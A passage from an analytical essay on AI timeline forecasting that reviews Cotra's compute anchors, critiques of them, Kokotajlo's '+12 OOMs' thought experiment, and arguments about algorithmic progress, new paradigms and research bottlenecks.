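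Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox of a later model. Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's work in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. The table gives yearly growth factors. The first column comes from the inputs used above for the medium-horizon anchor, and the others follow Alexander's account:

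| | Cotra's inputs, 2025 to 2040 | Assumed, according to Alexander | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest run | 1.9 | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Alexander's assumed total is higher than the total for 2025 to 2040, perhaps because Cotra expected spending to grow faster before 2025. By his figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other quarter comes from physical computation, partly because Cotra and Davidson left out the trend towards longer training runs.

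A rough calculation shows how much this matters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes

t = ln(10^11) / ln(g).

With g = 3.6 this is 20 years, which gives 2040. With g = 10.7 it is just under 11 years, which gives about 2031. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, he got 2030. (Cotra's own date is later than 2040 because she expected growth in spending to slow and improvements in algorithms to run out.)

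Cotra had warned that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she described her estimates as "very much in flux". Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on the narrow test. Alexander's explanation is that by 2012 researchers had already found most of the easy gains on tasks like AlexNet's, while the hardest tasks still had a lot of room for improvement.

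At least two readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster progress and criticised Cotra for entering single values where she should have used a range. A range for algorithmic progress would have raised the model's probability for early dates.

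Alexander's correction has the same weakness. Estimates of algorithmic progress still range from about twofold to fiftyfold a year, and the threefold figure is near the bottom. With the same growth in physical computation, twofold progress puts the date in 2033, tenfold in 2027 and fiftyfold in 2025. Since 2025 has passed without transformative AI, either progress on the relevant work is slower than fiftyfold, or the requirement is higher than 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or effective compute does not translate into transformative AI as the calculation assumes.

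If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the 10^28 FLOP from a year on Colossus 2 in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is more than the lifetime anchor's median and just under the short-horizon anchor's. By Cotra's probabilities, there is therefore a roughly 15% chance that such a training run would be enough, or somewhat more if we count the lower compute requirements within the other anchors' ranges.

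Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds and are still not AGI. He seems to confuse the length of a task with the time before a model gets feedback in training. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next token, which is about as short a horizon as possible, yet the models can do some tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the idea that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones.

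Alexander sees no new paradigm so far of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The main surprise was that models improved faster from 2024, when developers began to let them reason at length before answering. But Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to also argue that AI would arrive before 2050 either way, because if deep learning were too slow, researchers would have decades to find something better.

It is too early to say that Cotra's forecast has failed. One commenter on an effective altruism forum noted that her definition of transformative AI requires extraordinary economic growth, and still expected such growth in about 2045. Alexander mostly writes about AGI, which might exist for years before the economy grows by 20% a year.

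### Would better data have changed the answer?

A commenter on Alexander's article doubted that one bad input explains the late date. The commenter suggested that a forecast of AI by 2030 might have seemed absurd in 2020, so if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else until the result looked respectable. The commenter considered this the motivated thinking that most people do, not dishonesty.

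There is some evidence for this. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and wrote that the change came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and less from events. General opinion was also moving toward earlier dates. The commenter counted about five changes to the model in that update, and none was a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. So a reasonable person could have set some of the model's other inputs differently in 2020.

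Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about the most important input, because she had found only one suitable study of neural networks. Most of her other estimates turned out to be close. The commenter also acknowledged that Cotra changed her median before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the event that most changed the public mood.

Neither of them can prove the point, since nobody knows what Cotra would have done with other data. But people have used her model to get medians ranging from 2030 to 2090, so it leaves plenty of room for such adjustments. Kokotajlo accepts that forecasters tend to fit models to their intuitions, but says that in his case working with the model changed his intuitions. That is a good reason to publish the inputs separately, as Cotra did, so that readers can check each one as data arrive.

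### How forecasters use compute now

Now that AI models do useful work, forecasters rely less on comparisons with brains. Many extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can complete and use computation to judge how long the trend can last.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, describes 2028 to 2032 as a possible make-or-break period. Until then, AI companies can keep growing quickly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. By 2032, at current growth rates, AI would already use a large share of all three, and a single training run might cost $1 trillion or more. Investors might refuse to pay that unless AI was already replacing workers on a large scale. After that, computation would grow only as fast as companies could build chip factories and improve the chips. This argument adds dates to Shulman's and implies that AGI may take much longer if it has not arrived by about 2032.

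Limited computation also helps to explain why forecasts moved later in 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but there were not enough chips to increase it to 100 minutes for ordinary use. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year. By July 2026 opinion had shifted again, and the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

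AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI much sooner than most. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In the spring of 2026 METR, which measures these task lengths, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as long as its tests can measure. According to Alexander, AI Futures guesses that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. Going from 16 hours to three working weeks takes about three doublings, and going to three working months takes about five. If the trend continues, AI will reach that range between the spring of 2027 and early 2028.

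That extrapolates from the group's figures, and its own model is more complicated. For example, AI Futures originally underestimated how much harder it gets to find new improvements, and correcting this moved its dates back by one to two years. Tasks in METR's tests are tidier than most real work, so an AI that can do a three-week task in a test may not be able to do a three-week project in an office.

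The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI to take much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. This implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The median superforecaster's date is 2047.

The gap of more than twenty years is partly due to different definitions. AI Futures is forecasting when AI will speed up AI research, while the panel's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But most benchmarks consist of tasks with a checker, and many of the occupations in the panel's definition don't have one.

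## What present methods might do with a trillion times more computation

Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP is hard to judge because nobody has seen what so much computation can do. Kokotajlo (2021) tried to make it easier with a story in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude). In the story, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and researchers spend the next five years working on the same ideas they had in reality. DeepMind actually used roughly 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, and OpenAI used about the same for GPT-3, so in the story each company uses 10^35. An ordinary academic project grows from 10^20 FLOP to 10^32.

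Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that somebody with a trillion times more computation would build transformative AI by the end of 2020. He meant this as a training test with a bound of 10^35 FLOP, not as a plan. One commenter calculated that, if each FLOP erases a million bits, a single run of this size would use almost three times the world's 2022 electricity output, even on computers at the thermodynamic limit of efficiency.

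To help readers answer, Kokotajlo sketched five projects, with the warning that he is not an AI scientist.

### Games, text, engineering and brains

OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar. AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar would have ten million times more, roughly as many as a human brain has synapses. Training it to play StarCraft with as much practice as AlphaStar had would take 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably take no more than this, since larger networks seem to need less practice to reach a given level. The researchers would then give it as much practice on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online shop, which comes to 3 × 10^34 FLOP (he rounds this to 10^34). They would use the rest of the budget to have it predict text, pictures and video, and chat with billions of people.

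The plan depends on OmegaStar learning general skills from all those games rather than 30,000 separate ones. It also has to keep learning well at that size, and some people Kokotajlo consulted worried that a much larger network of AlphaStar's type might even do worse.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a transformer of 10^17 parameters that learns from 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. Training it takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. The public then builds a library of functions, each a small job that the model does well, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones. The model learns to call these functions, combine them and write new ones. Kokotajlo calls a large system of such calls a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy could pursue one goal for years by leaving notes for itself. The researchers would set up 50,000 different bureaucracies, run each for 100 million calls, breed new ones from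 the best and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

He put the cost of the search at

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP.

A commenter pointed out that running a model takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, not six, which lowers the total to 5 × 10^34. But the calculation assumes one token per call. At a hundred tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10^36 FLOP, fifty times the budget. The researchers could bring the total back to 5 × 10^34 by cutting the numbers of bureaucracies and generations to 5,000 each.

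The data are a bigger problem. The model needs about 330,000 times as many tokens as GPT-3. If eight billion people each wrote a thousand words a day, they would take 34 years to write that much. Nearly all the data would therefore have to be video and audio, and the plan assumes that a model can learn as much from those as from text.

Skunkworks uses the computation for engineering. Companies already test designs in simulations. With a trillion times more computation, they could make each simulation a million times more detailed and test 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations. As a precedent, Kokotajlo cites antennas that an evolutionary program designed for a NASA spacecraft. Two conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, while two evolved ones reached 93% and took three person-months of work instead of five.

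Skunkworks depends on its simulations matching reality. A commenter who works in aerospace wrote that engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity. More computation would not supply those data. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and had never been sure that Skunkworks would be transformative.

In Neuromorph, researchers would scan a human brain, copy what they can see into a simulation and fill in the rest at random, within biological limits. A detailed model of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a brain of 10^11 neurons takes about 10^17 FLOP per second. Simulating it for a year takes roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which Kokotajlo rounds up to 10^25. The available computation is therefore enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, with each generation made by varying the most promising brains so far. He expects most of the early brains to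 produce gibberish.

Rohin Shah replied with the worm that has 302 neurons. Running 100 generations of 100 simulated worms for a day each would take

302 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about $3 of computation. If the method works for people, Shah wanted to know why nobody had a convincing worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder per neuron, because a worm's genes can give separate instructions to each of its 302 neurons, while human genes can't do that for billions. Shah pointed out that even a worm a hundred times harder would cost only $300. He expected the project to fail on details that nobody had specified, such as how to connect inputs to the brain, and thought that a search through all the possibilities would soon exhaust the budget.

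Shah's argument is stronger here. Kokotajlo needs only something that learns, not a faithful copy of a brain, so his task is easier than the one the worm's modellers failed at. But although he ranked Neuromorph as the least likely of the five to succeed, he still gave it more than a 50% chance, and a search that nobody has made work for $300 is weak support for such a high number.

### Replaying evolution

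The remaining project, Crystal Nights, is for people who think that neural networks lack some essential ingredient. Researchers would build a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures and simulate their evolution in the hope that it produces the ingredient. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP assumes 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that does about 10^4 FLOP per second. Simulating them all takes 10^25 FLOP per second, and the total comes from doing so for a billion years of evolution.

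*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* allows only 10^35, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two orders of magnitude. The designers could also make big brains easy to feed, let parents pass on part of what they have learned, and stop wasteful contests such as growing ever larger antlers. They could scatter machines around the simulated world that give food to any creature that solves a puzzle. Dog breeding changes animals much faster than natural selection does, and he expects the same of breeding for intelligence.

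In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made an earlier, much less certain estimate of how fast a machine would have to be to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. They started with about 10^24 neurons in the world's insects and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gave 10^25. The machine would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on whether the neuron model is very crude or very detailed.

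Cotra's figure is a total and theirs is a speed, so we multiply theirs by the seconds in a year to compare them. This gives about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which exceeds Kokotajlo's budget by 3.5 to 16.5 orders of magnitude, compared with six for Cotra's estimate. The low end of their range may be too low. Their least demanding neuron model takes about 1 FLOP per second, and multiplying that by 10^25 neurons and a billionfold speed-up gives 10^34 FLOP per second, not 10^31. The yearly total is then 3 × 10^41 FLOP, very close to Cotra's.

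*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* estimates how much computation animals have done from the energy they have used and the computation a human body or brain performs per joule. Its upper bounds are 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on calories and 6 × 10^40 based on brain energy use. These should be generous, because the average animal probably computes less efficiently than a person, but they are less than one order of magnitude below Cotra's estimate.

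Most of the uncertainty is about how much computation the shortcuts would save. Shulman and Bostrom agree that an engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but they could not tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. By Cotra's estimate, Crystal Nights would just miss its target with a saving of 5 orders of magnitude and would succeed easily with 10.

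The virtual world needs computation, as do the brains in it. Kokotajlo calculated that 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second, a modest addition to Cotra's estimate, would provide the power of a good graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. A millionth of that computation would cover about 500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Andorra, in the same detail for the same length of time. He doesn't think the physics has to be accurate, as long as the world is complex in the right ways. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature, but nobody knows how simple it can be.

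Even a perfect replay of evolution might not produce intelligence. Perhaps intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, because there are no observers on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve. So our own evolution doesn't by itself show that evolution would produce intelligence again. How much this weakens the argument depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the fossil record still rules out many of the ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, and that evolution should leave us somewhat more confident in human-level AI.

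### From 90% to a date

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would appear in his story. He would have said 99%, because he could think of no plausible way for all five projects to fail, but he lowered the figure out of caution.

The case is weaker than the number of projects suggests, because the projects share assumptions. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both depend on very large networks continuing to improve, and three of the five rely on a blind search finding general ability. If the five projects were independent and each had a 50% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But if there were a 20% chance that some common obstacle would defeat them all, the chance of at least one success could not exceed 80%.

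Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80% after discussing the post with other people. He had come to take more seriously the possibility that larger networks would stop improving, or that transformative AI would need practice at very long tasks.

Cotra's distribution corresponds to an answer of 50%. To see how an answer of 80% would change her forecast, he multiplied all her probabilities below 10^35 FLOP by 80/50, or 1.6, and reduced those above it. Her model reaches a 30% chance of transformative AI a little after 2040. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 48%, so the median moves from just after 2050 to just after 2040.

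The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered 65%, and gave 25% for 10^29 FLOP or less. Kokotajlo guessed from these answers that the median requirement was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. When he entered that figure in a later forecasting model, he got a 50% chance of extremely rapid AI progress by 2033.

*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* questions the inference from what 10^35 FLOP could do to earlier AI timelines. One reviewer compared it to learning that somebody could build a thing for a trillion dollars, which is no evidence about whether a million would be enough. On this view, the five projects should raise the probability of success only for amounts of computation near 10^35 FLOP, since they were designed for that amount.

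Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to building a bridge. If you have no idea how much steel a new bridge will need, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you rule out larger amounts, and every smaller amount becomes more likely. Another reviewer objected that this works only if the evidence bears equally on all the remaining possibilities. Somebody might expect AI at 10^27 FLOP only if a particular trick works, and the five projects provide no evidence about that trick.

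The numbers show how much this matters. Take somebody who gives a 10% chance to 10^29 FLOP or less, spreads another 40% evenly over the next six orders of magnitude and leaves 50% above 10^35. The story persuades them to move 30 percentage points from above 10^35 to below it. The last column of the table counts four years for each order of magnitude, as in Cotra's model:

| Where the 30 points go | Chance by 10^29 FLOP | Median requirement | Median date moves earlier by |
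|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere below 10^35, in proportion | 16% | 1.5 × 10^32 | 11 years |
| Evenly between 10^29 and 10^35 | 10% | 2.7 × 10^32 | 10 years |
| Only between 10^34 and 10^35 | 10% | 1.5 × 10^34 | 3 years |

So the objection about tricks hardly affects the median, though it matters for estimating the chance of AI within a few years. The objection about dollars affects the median, but it requires an odd distribution. The last row puts almost 37% of the probability on a single order of magnitude just below 10^35 and leaves only 20% for everything above. Kokotajlo asked how anyone could be so much more confident in eleven extra orders of magnitude than in thirteen, and the reviewers had no convincing answer.

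### What would the computation buy?

A more damaging criticism came from a commenter who liked the question but not the five projects. The commenter objected that Kokotajlo describes how much computation each project would use but leaves readers to imagine the results. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to saying that engineers would run more simulations.

The commenter applied the same test to Amp(GPT-7). With no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, somebody could already have bred 1,600 GPT-3 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, with 10,000 calls each, but nobody had done so. The post doesn't explain why 50,000 generations would be enough if 1,600 are too few. We can't judge that from the number of generations without knowing what ability each additional one tends to add.

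Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said he had mainly wanted to pose the question, and had left out the supporting arguments partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. These arguments extrapolate from existing systems. Language models had improved steadily with size and had gained abilities, such as learning from a few examples, that their makers had not directly trained them for. He would have welcomed a post explaining why his designs would fail.

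His reply supports OmegaStar and the model inside Amp(GPT-7), because researchers had a trend to extend in those cases. It gives little support to Crystal Nights or Neuromorph, for which there was no trend in 2021.

Another commenter, the AI researcher David Krueger, thought the best use of the computation might be an automated search for better learning methods. He gave only about a 15% chance that current methods were close to the best possible. Such a search would make Kokotajlo's answer more likely to be right, but it would also make the restriction to "2020's ideas" less clear, since a program that uses only old ideas could discover a new one.

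Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to estimate how computation affects ability. For AI systems already near the level of top professionals, it estimates that ten times the effective compute allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the middle would rank about 300,000th, someone three above would rank about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best.

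The main evidence is test results. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on an American college admission test, 1.2 higher on a law school test and 1.9 higher on school calculus. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on its predecessor by about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1.

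Other comparisons give higher figures. People whose brains are 12% (one standard deviation) larger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase is about twenty successive increases of 12%, which would add six standard deviations. Redwood Research gives this comparison less weight than the past record of AI models, because it expects progress from automated AI research to follow that record, at least at first. It also notes that six may be too high, since brain size may correlate with other traits that improve brain function.

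If the rate of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude held over the whole range, Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude would add about 14 standard deviations. Even a model that started four below the median professional would end up ten above, beyond any person who has ever lived. The commenter wanted this kind of argument, but it has weak points. Redwood Research intended the estimate for systems that already match top experts, and describes its error bars as huge. OpenAI's o-series also used a way of training models to reason that nobody had in 2020, so its gains are weak evidence of what the methods of 2020 would have done.

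### What has happened since GPT-3

By 2025, the highest published estimates of the computation in a single training run had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's. By these estimates, training runs have already covered a little over three of the thought experiment's twelve orders of magnitude.

Algorithms have also improved. If they became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the total gain in effective compute is 1,600 × 3^5, or nearly 400,000-fold. Such a run is then equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, nearly halfway to 10^35 on a logarithmic scale. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, predicted that hardware and algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, the evidence up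 to mid-2026 roughly supports that pace.

According to the scorecard, GPT-5.4 scores about 83% on a set of tasks from professional work, and Claude Fable 5 scores about 80% on a hard programming test. Today's AI agents closely resemble the bureaucracies in Amp(GPT-7): a language model divides up a job, calls tools and other copies of itself, and keeps notes. Developers built these systems with far less than 10^34 FLOP and without breeding thousands of bureaucracies.

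But they did not get there with the methods of 2020. In 2021 DeepMind reported that making its language models larger did little for their mathematics and logical reasoning. Models later became very good at both, but by then developers were also training them on problems whose answers could be checked automatically and letting them reason at length before answering. We can't tell how far a plain transformer would have got with the same computation, because nobody has spent 5 × 10^26 FLOP on training one the old way. The old methods might never have got there, so Yudkowsky's objection to efficiency multipliers applies to the conversion above.

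If we accept the conversion, the first half of Kokotajlo's range has been tried without producing transformative AI, which should lower his estimate. In his discussion with the reviewers, he gave about 40% to 10^29 FLOP or less and about 40% to the six orders of magnitude above it. Removing the first 40% leaves 60%, of which 40 points lie below 10^35, so his 80% falls to 67%. By the same calculation, Carlsmith's 65% falls to 53%, and the 50% of the imaginary reader in the table falls to 44%. The three answers are now closer together.

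Kokotajlo could fairly reply that it is too soon to remove the whole 40%, because economic effects may lag behind the models. In 2021 he expected that if six orders of magnitude were enough, it would happen by 2030.

These lower probabilities don't push the forecast back much, because effective compute has grown so quickly. If it keeps growing tenfold a year, it will rise from 10^29 FLOP in 2025 to 10^35 in about 2031, roughly twenty years before Cotra's original median.

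## New ideas: when they come, what they need, and what hardware awaits them

Extrapolating effective compute to 10^35 FLOP gives the date by which known methods will have been fairly tested. If they fail, the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody has a better idea, how much computation people need to find it, and how much is available when they do.

### Steady gains and breakthroughs

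Most improvements in methods let developers reach a known result with somewhat less compute, while a few make a new result possible. Eth and Davidson (2025) admit in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the distinction is not sharp, because a developer who trains more efficiently can train a larger model with the same compute, and larger models often have new abilities.

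The difference is clearest when a new method changes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. A search through every setting of 133 on-off switches takes about 10^40 operations. If efficiency improved threefold a year and hardware stayed the same, the search would fit within a supercomputer-year after about 25 years. A method that needed n^3 operations for n switches would take only 2.4 million, so a phone could run it the day it was discovered. Forecasters can extrapolate steady gains, but a breakthrough of this kind can suddenly make an infeasible task easy.

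Breakthroughs seem to account for most of the measured progress in language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. All other improvements together contribute only a factor of 2.6.

They left out better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because they thought the published estimates (up to threefold and 1.68-fold) were too uncertain. Including both in full would lower the share of the two big changes to 74%. Also, the better balance came from correcting a rule about how to divide up computation, which is hardly a new paradigm. The transformer alone still accounts for well over half of the explained gain, although this depends on extrapolating from very small networks.

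### Nine years since the transformer

Nobody can fit a trend to a single event, but people still have to guess when the next one will come. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which Scott Alexander published in May 2026, addresses readers who think that language models can't become AGI and who conclude that AGI must be far away. He lists six landmarks on the road to today's models:

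- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- training on human feedback, which led to chatbots, in 2022
- letting models reason at length in 2024

Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong when it adopted the transformer, so Alexander asks how soon we should expect another advance as big as that one. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. He estimates a 25% chance of such an advance within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

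He doesn't show a formula, but a simple one gives his numbers. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between the transformer and the next equal advance. The share f of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole gap lasts 9/f years, and no more than t years remain if f is at least 9/(9 + t). So the chance of an equal advance within t years is

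1 − 9/(9 + t) = t/(9 + t).

This is 25% for three years, 50% for nine and 75% for 27.

The formula uses nothing except the time since the last comparable advance, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as comparable:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 | 60% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
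| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% |

The formula also doesn't account for how often such advances have come in the past. If we exclude the last two landmarks as smaller, Alexander's list has three advances in the nearly seventy years since the first neural networks. At that average rate, the chance of one in the next three years is about 12%. The rate since 2010, one advance in sixteen years, gives 17%. Three events are a very small sample, and Alexander chose them by looking back from language models, so these figures are no more reliable than his, but they suggest that 25% is somewhat high.

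It isn't absurdly high, though, and his conclusion needs only a modest probability. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer can't rule out AGI in the next few years. The idea might already be published. Few people in 2018 would have ranked the transformer with deep learning, and Alexander expects laboratories to have plenty of untried proposals.

He also thinks a new idea would pay off faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the big machines now exist. His last argument is that new paradigms have usually let scaling continue where an older method stalled, so progress should resume soon after language models stop improving, and at about the same rate. This argument is weaker, because his own list has a 43-year gap after 1967, which meant a long wait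 for people working on neural networks in that period.

### Would more researchers shorten the wait?

Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound. He grants that ideas may get harder to find, but says fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown faster than is normal for a science, and AI will add to their efforts.

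Shulman and Sandberg took the opposite view in 2010. They thought that the necessary insights had to come one after another and that extra people would do little to speed this up. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg supported this by noting that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

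Economists express how much extra researchers help by treating the speed of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Ten times the staff makes progress ten times faster if λ is 1, about three times faster if λ is 0.5, and no faster if λ is 0.

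Sandberg's example, in which 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, holds for any λ below 1, so it doesn't show that extra researchers are useless. At λ = 0.5, the larger group would still do more than three years of the smaller group's work in one year.

His stronger claim was that inventions in AI came hardly any faster in 2010 than they had in the past. One possible explanation is that λ is close to zero, in which case adding many more researchers, human or artificial, will not help much. Another is that ideas got harder to find about as quickly as the field grew, in which case a sudden jump in research effort would speed up invention, at least for a while. We can't tell from historical averages which explanation is right.

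The record since 2010 slightly favours Alexander, because the last three gaps in his list are seven, five and two years. But recent events look more important in any such list, and the latest two may be smaller advances. If Sandberg was right, his claim would remove the reason for expecting the idea sooner, but it would not by itself lengthen Alexander's estimate, which counts only calendar years.

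Hiring more human researchers doesn't make any one of them think faster, but an AI researcher might also think faster when run on faster hardware. Reasoning that has to be done step by step would then take less time, though an experiment that trains a network for a month would still take a month unless somebody provided more chips.

### The computation that goes into a discovery

In his well-known essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as computers got faster. Sutton suggests that ideas that can use a lot of computation tend to win, but he doesn't address when people will come up with them.

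Sara Hooker argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the machines and software of its day, even if a rival is better. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors were badly suited to the work. Then people discovered that graphics chips, designed for video games, were very good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

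This suggests that inadequate hardware caused part of the 43-year gap in Alexander's list. The methods existed in outline, but nobody could test them cheaply or fix their flaws.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each one adds up the computation in the experiments that introduced it. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Colossus 2 does that much in a tenth of a second, and at the rental price used earlier, that computation would cost less than $60.

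A quarter of the 36 improvements took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Their inventors didn't need to train a model to show that the result was unchanged, though some needed many chips to test that the method worked across a large machine. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if nobody could have used more computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2.

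However, among the ideas that needed a significant amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year in Barnett's data, so researchers' spending on experiments nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical idea in this group will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

That doesn't prove that new ideas need so much computation. Researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments, and Barnett points out that people with less computation would probably use it more carefully. His figures also cover only published work on the main stage of training, and they leave out failed attempts, earlier work on which an idea depends, and later tests at large scale. Finding an idea therefore takes more computation than the experiments in the paper that introduced it, perhaps a lot more.

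Small experiments showed the transformer's value because its advantage was already large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017. The rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text was harder to find. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of the extra computation into the network. DeepMind published a better rule two years later, but the two rules give similar results at the sizes OpenAI had tested and differ greatly only in bigger runs. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments. An equally clever team with a smaller computer could easily have made the same mistake.

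### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure where AI research lies between two extremes. A shortage of chips would not hold up discovery if researchers could always reach a result by reasoning alone, but if every idea needed a large experiment, extra researchers would soon be left waiting for a machine.

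They used the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up its research by adding researchers, but if σ is below 1, it can do so only up to a limit. If σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

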